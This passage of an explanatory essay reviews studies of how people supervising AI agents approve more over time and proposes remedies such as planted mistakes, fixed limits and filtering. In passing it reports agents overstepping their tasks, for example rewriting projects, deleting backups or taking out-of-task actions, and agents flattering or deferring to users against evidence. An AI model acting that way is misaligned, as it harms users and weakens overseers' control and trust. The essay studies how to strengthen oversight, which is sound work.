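| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rates are much lower here than for permission prompts because more than half of all reviews contained only comments. If Yu and colleagues ranked reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, as their description suggests, the last tenth came only from the most prolific reviewers, who may have been more approving to begin with. They also compared each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, which avoids this problem. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% less. This rise looks smaller partly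 because each half averages over many reviews instead of using only the earliest and latest ones.

Reviewers may have learned to trust good code, given in to a growing workload, or begun inspecting less carefully. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, mainly because line comments fell by 22% and fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose. They argue that a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

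The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful reviewing than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they are happy with a change. Suppose reviewers never comment on lines in pull requests they approve, and comment on the others as often as before. The share of reviews that weren't approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, which would reduce comments per review by 20% even if reviewers were just as careful. The actual drop was only slightly larger. This calculation is rough because reviewers do sometimes comment on changes they approve, but better code could have produced most of the decline.

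The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting, so we can't tell whether reviewers read faster or slower.

Reviewers seem to have become more lenient towards AI-written code in particular. In January 2025, people in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those from humans. By June, approval of human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

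Yu and colleagues also argue that reviewers' experience mattered more than the date, which would count against general improvement in the agents as the explanation. But each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the two are hard to separate. The agents received updates during the period, and although the typical pull request stayed about the same length, the researchers had no measure of code quality. The later approvals could have been less careful, better deserved, or both.

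### How serious people think past failures were

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) connect their results directly to the description-experience gap. They surveyed 73 frequent users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, exposing private information or continuing to run without making progress. Each participant read short scenarios for five of these. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, then rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

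Of the 365 ratings, 187 were for failures the participant had experienced. On a five-point scale, participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than did those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again.

The resemblance to the description-experience gap is loose, partly because the ratings measure severity rather than probability. In the running example, a severity rating concerns the 400-unit loss, not the weight a person gives to its 0.5% chance. Someone who lowers her rating from 5 to 4 thinks the failure does less harm, but she may think it is as likely as before or more likely. Many of the failures also weren't rare. Of the 17 people who rated an agent deferring to them against the evidence, 15 had experienced it. And everyone had just read a description, so the comparison was between people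 who had only a description and people who also had experience.

Milder cases could explain the result. An agent that goes beyond its task might tidy one extra file or rewrite half a project. Someone who has experienced this probably remembers something like the extra file, because small oversteps are likely to be more common, while someone who hasn't may imagine the rewritten project. Mittal and colleagues adjusted for average differences between the 23 kinds of failure, but not for how bad each participant's own case was. They also recruited only frequent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part.

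Experienced users may also know how to deal with a failure. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, discarded all of its work and redid the task by hand. Although this person called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, they now always inspect the changes instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Before the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked each participant to describe one occasion when an agent had not met expectations, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. Past failures may not come to mind without a cue, as the small-samples model assumes, but people asked for only one example would also leave out most of the failures they remembered.

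### Four explanations for rising approval

A reviewer who underweights a rare failure may notice a dangerous step and know the risk, but still approve it because few failures come to mind. A tired reviewer no longer has the energy to examine each request. A reviewer with justified trust has enough evidence to lower her estimate of the risk, which is consistent with Bayes' theorem when the stated figure is uncertain. A reviewer acting out of habit sees the familiar prompt and clicks before considering the request.

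These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What makes approval rise | What should reduce it again |
|---|---|---|
| Underweighting | seeing many successes | failures that come easily to mind |
| Fatigue | many requests in a short time | rest, or fewer requests |
| Justified trust | good evidence about this agent and this kind of task | a new agent or an unfamiliar task |
| Habit | giving the same response many times | a prompt that looks or works differently |

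Fatigue has the most support from people's own accounts. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues called reading and approving requests exhausting, and another said there was no way to go through them all. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had misused files or could be made to do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

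The reports don't include people who turned off prompts and had no trouble, so they can't show how risky the decision was. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so even a rested reviewer who read the whole prompt could approve something destructive.

Fewer requests don't always make people more careful. Yan asked another 35 participants to choose, before the simulated day began, whether to allow, forbid or be asked each time about each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the actions that exceeded the task went ahead, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Participants approved most of those actions when prompted. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too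 short to tire many people, and Yan recruited some of this group later. Setting rules may also have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

Fatigue or habit would best explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Seeing 50 harmless commands gives a tester little reason to approve a clearly dangerous one, unless the tester thinks the environment is safe. Since the decline happened within a session, the experiment can't distinguish fatigue from habit. A second session after a night's sleep would help, because a habit should remain after the tiredness has mostly passed.

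Habit is a less natural explanation for the increase in fully automatic approval over hundreds of sessions, because the user has to choose a setting that removes the prompts. She may have tired of the prompts over several months, or decided that the agent deserved more freedom. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. The researchers counted reputation as well as experience as a basis for trust, so some of this trust may have rested on little evidence.

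Trust explains the code reviews better than general fatigue does. If reviewers had approved more because they were overworked, they would probably also have approved more human-written code. But the pattern would be the same whether their belief that the agent was reliable was justified or not, or if many good experiences with the agent had led them to underweight rare failures.

Underweighting rare failures could have contributed to any of these results, but none of the studies isolates its effect. Researchers would have to know how risky the reviewer believed the approval was and whether she had noticed the dangerous step. In the planted-command experiment, for example, most testers who approved the command may never have read it.

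### An experiment that varies the stated risk

To test whether a clean record makes people give less weight to a stated risk of a rare failure, researchers would need to tell participants different risks, show only some of them a clean record, and compare how much the stated risk affects each group's decisions. Yan's simulated day is a useful starting point because every participant saw the same scripted actions, but the harmful actions would have to be much rarer and participants would need some money at stake.

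Suppose people are paid to supervise a simulated agent. Approving a plan earns them 1 cent if it succeeds and costs them 400 cents if it fails, while rejecting it earns nothing. Half of the participants read that 0.1% of plans fail, and the other half read that 0.5% do. Everyone knows that a random draw decides each result, so past results give them no new information. On average, approving a plan earns 0.6 cents at the lower failure rate and loses 1.005 cents at the higher one.

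Within each half, some people decide about a plan immediately, while the others first watch 100 plans run. At a failure rate of 0.5%, about 61 in 100 of these watchers will see no failure, and at 0.1% about 90 will. Because they all watch the same number of plans, whether they see a failure depends only on chance. If participants instead saw results only for plans they approved, the cautious ones would see fewer results and so be more likely to see no failures.

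The important result is how far approval differs between the two stated risks. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented figures.

| Group | Approve at a stated 0.1% | Approve at a stated 0.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Clean record, if people still use the stated risk | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Clean record, if people discount the stated risk | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

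The clean record raises approval in both cases, so a rise alone wouldn't show that people had discounted the stated risk, because they might just have become more comfortable with the task. With about 200 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point fall in the difference. Since some watchers would see a failure, they would need about 950 participants altogether, which is fewer than Anthropic hired.

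More groups of participants could separate the explanations. Some could click through 100 approvals without seeing any results. If they changed as much as those who saw results, repetition alone would be enough to explain the shift. Others could make their final decision the next day, when they were no longer tired, or with a prompt that worked differently, to interrupt any habit.

Researchers could also ask participants to state the chance of failure just before the final decision. Someone who still said 0.5%, understood the payments and approved anyway might well be underweighting the risk, though she might simply enjoy the gamble. To study justified trust, researchers could tell another group that the 0.5% came from one failure in 200 tests. Those participants would have good reason to lower their estimate somewhat after 100 successes.

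Finally, some of the plans could contain a dangerous step that a careful reader would recognise. Participants would have to open a plan to read it, so the researchers would know whether they had looked. Asking participants afterwards what the plan contained would help to distinguish those who missed the step from those who noticed it and accepted the risk.

Losing $4 in an experiment is much less serious than losing a customer database, and reviewing 100 plans in one sitting is very different from reviewing them for months at work. A company could run a longer version of the experiment with its own reviewers by telling randomly chosen teams the agent's measured failure rate before they start. If those teams were more careful than the others in the first week but no different after several hundred clean approvals, the clean approvals probably weakened the warning's effect. But some reviewers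 might have forgotten the figure, so the company would have to keep it on the screen throughout.

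## Ways to make reviewers take rare failures into account

A reviewer may approve a dangerous plan because she has never seen a failure, because past failures don't come to mind, because she no longer reads carefully, or because her team has come to accept the danger. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. Researchers have tested few of the remedies on people who supervise AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

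| Problem | Possible remedies | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has seen no failures | pooled records, simulated outcomes | gambles |
| Failures have little influence on her choices | small, frequent consequences | simulations, a laboratory game, university exams |
| She checks less carefully | planted mistakes with feedback | visual searches |
| Her team's standard has slipped | fixed limits, separate review of near misses | accident investigations |
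| She gets too many requests | automatic filters, rotation, rules written in advance | a simulated day with an AI agent |

### Showing reviewers more outcomes

The simplest remedy for short records is to pool them. In the running example, where 0.5% of plans fail, 61 in 100 reviewers see no failure in 100 approvals. If ten reviewers combine their records, the chance that all 1,000 plans succeeded is below 1%. The pooled record can still be misleading, because approving looks worthwhile if no more than two of the 1,000 plans failed, which happens about 12% of the time. With a pool of 10,000 plans, the record would almost never make approving look worthwhile.

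The format of the pooled record also matters. In experiments by Yechiam and colleagues, repeated summaries of outcomes led people to take more risk. Instead of counting failures, a company could report total gains and losses, such as "10,000 approvals gained 9,950 units and lost 20,000", but we don't know if this would work better.

A company could also let reviewers experience failures in a simulation. It could make exactly 5 of 1,000 simulated plans fail, which would remove sampling error. But a reviewer who recalls only a few of those plans when she decides will still rarely think of a failure.

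The simulation could include more failures than really occur. A reviewer who recalls five cases will reject most plans only if about 13% of the cases she remembers are failures. Someone with 200 clean approvals would need about 30 simulated failures to reach that share. She might reasonably ignore failures she knows are invented. If she treated them like real ones, she would also reject most plans when a failure costs only 100 units and approving is the better choice.

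Another option is to show the reviewer a list of past outcomes, so that she doesn't have to rely on memory. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, presented the same gambles in two ways to 360 people and 20 language models. One version stated the probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The other listed 20 or 100 simulated outcomes. People's choices were closer to maximizing expected value when they read the lists.

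This evidence only weakly supports showing reviewers a full record. Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, and the 70% example contains no rare event. Most lists of 100 plans with a 0.5% failure rate would contain no failures, so a useful list would have to be much longer. A reviewer who gives a stated 0.5% risk too much weight would become less cautious if a list moved her choices closer to expected value.

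### Small, frequent consequences

Workers often neglect safety precautions even when they themselves are at risk. In *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, Zohar and Erev (2007) attribute this to people giving too little weight to outcomes that come late, happen rarely or affect others. A plan's failure may come long after a reviewer approves it, happen rarely and affect other people. After comparing effective and ineffective safety programmes, Zohar and Erev conclude that rewards for safe conduct should be frequent, immediate, personally meaningful and large enough to outweigh the benefits of unsafe behaviour.

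In the running example, reading a plan takes 0.2 units of effort. Suppose a company penalises a reviewer whenever it catches her approving a plan she hasn't read. The table shows what she would do if she recalled five past cases before each decision. The average penalty for an unread approval is 0.6 units in every row, so reading is always the better policy.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty | Plans approved unread |
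|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 30% | 2 | 17% |
| 10% | 6 | 59% |
| 1% | 60 | 95% |

These figures leave out the 400-unit failures, which would hardly change them. A small penalty she nearly always incurs affects her behaviour much more than a large one she rarely incurs.

*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar pattern in simulations of people who rely partly on small samples. Breaking a rule saved them 2 points but brought an average fine of 3. The enforcer tried to punish every violation from the start. When it detected 90% of violations, people broke the rule 11% of the time. When it detected only 10% and fined them nine times as much, they broke it 54% of the time. Erev and colleagues conclude that trying to punish every violation loses its advantage when the chance of detection is below about 30%.

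They then tested the idea with 80 students, who played in groups of four for 200 rounds. One unmarked button always paid 1 point. The other stood for breaking a rule, and paid 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. The computer could punish each group up to 200 times. In half the groups it punished no more than one student per round, and the students broke the rule 67% of the time. In the others it punished every violation until the punishments ran out, and the students broke the rule 8% of the time. These groups needed only 56 punishments on average, because the students soon stopped breaking the rule.

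So punishment that is early and certain can take few resources. But the experiment doesn't show that the students who kept breaking the rule were underweighting a rare punishment. If all four pressed the risky button, each had a 1 in 4 chance of getting nothing but still earned 2.25 points on average, more than the 1 point for obeying.

Erev and colleagues also ran a field trial in seven university exams. Invigilators usually drew a map of the students' seats as soon as an exam began, which distracted them just when a look or a quiet warning could have stopped the first attempts to cheat. Each exam took place in two rooms. In one, chosen at random, the invigilators waited 50 minutes before drawing the map. In all seven exams, students in that room later reported less cheating than students in the other room. If the delay had made no difference, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

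The trial measured students' impressions of how much cheating there was compared with other exams, not cheating itself. More attentive invigilators could have changed those impressions without changing how much students cheated. The researchers also assumed that the invigilators would use the extra time to give mild warnings.

In plan review, the main difficulty with penalising unread approvals is detecting them. Software can record whether a reviewer opened a plan and how long it stayed on her screen, but not whether she read it. Penalties may also push people towards another risk. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave participants a safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax led to safer choices, but a heavy one made choices less safe, possibly because people switched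 to the untaxed risky option. If a company penalised unread approvals, its reviewers might turn off the permission prompts.

A reward for checking, like the small bonus that worked well in the experiment by Roth and colleagues, avoids that incentive. But a reviewer could collect such a bonus by opening a plan without reading it, unless the company paid it only when the reviewer found something.

### Planted mistakes

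A company can plant dangerous plans among the real ones so that reviewers come across them more often. Some airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and many companies send their employees fake scam emails. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for people who use AI advice, called a reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output and checks whether the user notices them.

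The investigator first decides which mistakes would matter, and then how realistic the drill can be without risking harm. After the drill, she checks for any damage and explains the exercise to the user. A user who missed a mistake gets a warning, then training if they keep missing them. Hunter and colleagues suggest that the AI system can write the mistakes itself. For example, they told GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question, and it linked a heart sound to the wrong disorder.

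They have not tried the drills on real users. The closest evidence is from visual search tasks, where Becker and colleagues found that adding targets with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target they added. A reviewer who has practised on deleted backups might still overlook an agent that emails a password file to a stranger. Epping and colleagues' participants also raised more false alarms when they saw more targets, so the reviewer might reject more safe plans.

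Planted plans would also help a company measure how well its reviewers catch failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a reviewer has to read about 4,000 plans to see 20 that would fail. If one plan in 20 is a planted failure, she sees 20 planted failures in 400 plans. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many she misses, as long as the planted failures are about as hard to recognise as real ones.

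Changing her behaviour may take more planted plans. If one plan in 20 is planted, a reviewer who recalls five past cases will think of a planted one only 23% of the time, compared with 67% if one in five is planted. At the higher rate, she would read one planted plan for every four real ones, at a cost of 0.05 units per real plan. The company loses far more, 1.8 units per plan, if she stops reading, although constant testing might exhaust her patience.

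A drill can be almost harmless when the reviewer is approving an agent's actions, because the dangerous command only has to appear on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. False advice is harder to contain, because a doctor may act on a wrong diagnosis before the investigator can step in. Hunter and colleagues recommend using a separate training environment when the danger is too great, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

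Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted mistake should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked, start to distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They also note that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn to recognize planted plans, which would make the results less informative.

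Missing a planted mistake doesn't prove that someone relies too much on AI. Hunter and colleagues themselves define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw in a 30-step plan might have written a worse plan herself. To show over-reliance, the investigator would need to know how well she works without the AI system.

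### Limits that a team cannot waive

Planted mistakes won't help a team that recognises a dangerous step and has decided to accept it. That team needs a limit it can't relax on its own. For example, software could block the deletion of a backup until someone has tested another copy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying beforehand what an agent may do without approval. They also recommend that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its output is approved.

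Someone outside the team should control exceptions. At NASA, the manager who imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters could also waive it, so the constraint did not stop the standard from slipping.

Strict limits also block some useful plans. In the running example, stopping a failing plan saves 400 units and blocking a safe one loses 1, so a limit is worthwhile if it blocks fewer than 400 safe plans for each failing one it stops. But if exceptions take weeks to approve, people may look for ways around the limit.

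An auditor from another team can look for near misses that the reviewers no longer notice. Suppose again that 5% of plans contain a dangerous step, and one in ten of those plans does serious damage. If the reviewers approve everything, an auditor who reads 100 approved plans will find about five dangerous ones, and the reading will take 20 units of effort. Without the audit, the team would have to approve about 1,000 plans before five of them failed, and those failures would do 2,000 units of damage.

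The auditor should compare each plan with the original rule before learning how it turned out. Otherwise she may make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who judged a lucky manager about as favourably as a successful one. It would help if reviewers wrote down their own opinion of each plan before seeing the agent's recommendation, a measure Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. The auditor could then see whether a reviewer had noticed the danger and accepted it.

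Mitchell and colleagues base their recommendations on earlier research into automation and human judgment, and don't test whether the measures improve decisions about AI agents. The shuttle investigations also did not compare the organisation they studied with one that had firmer limits.

### Fewer decisions for each reviewer

A reviewer who faces hundreds of requests may do better if she gets only the important ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. Automatic checks can handle properties that don't need human judgment.

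Filtering would also make dangerous plans less rare among those the reviewer reads. Suppose an automatic check clears 90% of plans, and none of these would have failed. Of the plans that reach the reviewer, 5% would fail, ten times the original rate. She would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failing plan in any 100 she reads.

In practice, the check will clear some failing plans, so the table uses an assumed rate of one in ten. It shows the cost per plan submitted, leaving out safe plans that the reviewer rejects by mistake.

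| Arrangement | Failing plans the reviewer misses | Cost of failures | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads every plan | 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| She reads the 10% that the check passes on | 30% of those she sees | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| She reads the 10% that the check passes on | 15% of those she sees | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The filter saves little if her attention stays the same, but much more if regularly encountering dangerous plans halves the share she misses. The experiments on visual search make some improvement plausible, but none tested this arrangement.

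Breaks, shifts and rotation can reduce fatigue further, but rotation makes it more likely that a reviewer will see no failures. If 20 reviewers share 10,000 approvals equally, about 8% will see no failures, compared with 61% if 100 reviewers share them. A company that rotates its reviewers therefore has more reason to pool their records.

### Permission rules written beforehand

People could also make some decisions before an agent starts work. Yan tested this in August 2026 as part of the simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group decided on all 18 actions individually. A second group decided on ten, after a language model had already allowed the other eight. A third group set rules by choosing "allow", "never" or "ask" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

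| Group | People | Requests per person | Approved when asked about an action beyond the task | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model allowed some actions | 44 | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The language model cut the number of requests by 44% and still forwarded all seven actions that went beyond the task. The test of the model was small, with only 18 scripted actions, but it shows that people can receive far fewer requests without becoming much more likely to approve the wrong ones.

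The participants' own rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Every request for private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, although they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that every such request would go beyond the task.

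Stating a preference beforehand didn't commit people to it either. Before the simulation, participants had said how they wanted an agent to handle various actions. Those in the rules group later received 56 requests for out-of-task actions they had said the agent should never take, and approved 24.

Yan cautions that the 66.8% approval rate isn't causal evidence that writing rules makes people more lenient, because the rules determined which requests people saw. Someone who chose "never" for private information got no requests about it. The remaining requests went to people who may have been more willing to approve them, while participants in the other groups saw requests for all seven actions.

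This selection can't account for the whole difference, though. The rules group faced 245 actions beyond the task and approved 133 of them when asked. Even if they had refused all the others, including 15 that their rules allowed, their approval rate would have been 54%, still well above the 40% in the group that decided on every action.

We can't tell what caused the rest of the difference. Having fewer requests probably doesn't explain it, since the group with the language model had about as few. The two designs also differed in which other requests people saw and when.

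Yan did not randomly assign the people who joined the rules group later. Among people recruited earlier, the rules group's block rate for actions beyond the task was 25 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. So the later recruits don't explain the weaker protection, although this comparison included only 16 rule-writers. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the rules arrangement as a whole protected people less than deciding on each action did, but it doesn't show that writing rules caused people to approve more of the requests they saw.

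The rules group reported feeling about as much in control as the others, so a company shouldn't rely on its reviewers' impressions to find out whether a permission system works.

Stricter rules might have worked better, but the 16 "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Outside a scripted simulation, software must also recognise which rule applies to an action. Yan tested this separately by having a language model classify 120 tools from their descriptions. The model's classifications would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

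### Language models as reviewers

A company could have a language model review the plans instead. A model doesn't get tired, and past approvals can't influence it during a review unless its input includes them. But if one long conversation contains hundreds of decisions, the model has a record of outcomes and may respond to it much as people do.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* reports an experiment in which two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made 100 repeated choices with full feedback. In one problem, they chose between a sure 0 and a gamble that gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The models took the gamble 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and input format, while people took it 71% of the time. When the rare outcome was a gain, Gemini neglected it more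 than people did, and GPT-4o mini neglected it less.

The models mainly followed the latest result. After the gamble lost 10 points, they usually avoided it on the next trial but had mostly returned to it by the trial after that. Averaged over four problems, they chose the option that had just done better 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Even when every prompt included the full history, the models didn't reliably choose the option with the better average.

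Some more recent models handle a list of outcomes much better. Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, usually chose the option with the higher expected value. Their choices changed only moderately when they read a list of outcomes instead of the probabilities. The choices of conversational models and most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models changed a great deal. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the open models and concluded that reasoning and conversational models differed mainly because of training in mathematical reasoning.

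The way an operator asks for a decision can also affect which option a model chooses. When Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models moved closer to the choice with the higher expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well than asking for a short one.

A model can calculate correctly and still make a sampling error. If its only information is a list of 100 successful plans, it will correctly calculate that approving gains 1 unit on average, but it will underestimate the risk of the next plan because the list contains no failures. A human reviewer with a clean record makes the same error. An operator would have to give the model the stated risk too. Neither study shows how a model would combine stated risk with past outcomes, because the models were given either probabilities or outcomes but never both.

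These were also choices between gambles with every amount written out, whereas a reviewing model has to recognise that a step is dangerous before it can weigh the risk. If one model reviews all of a company's plans, it may repeatedly let through a danger that it tends to overlook. Planted mistakes could reveal such a weakness, and a company could give the model thousands of them without harming anyone's morale. The resulting miss rate would apply only to dangers like the ones the company had thought to plant.
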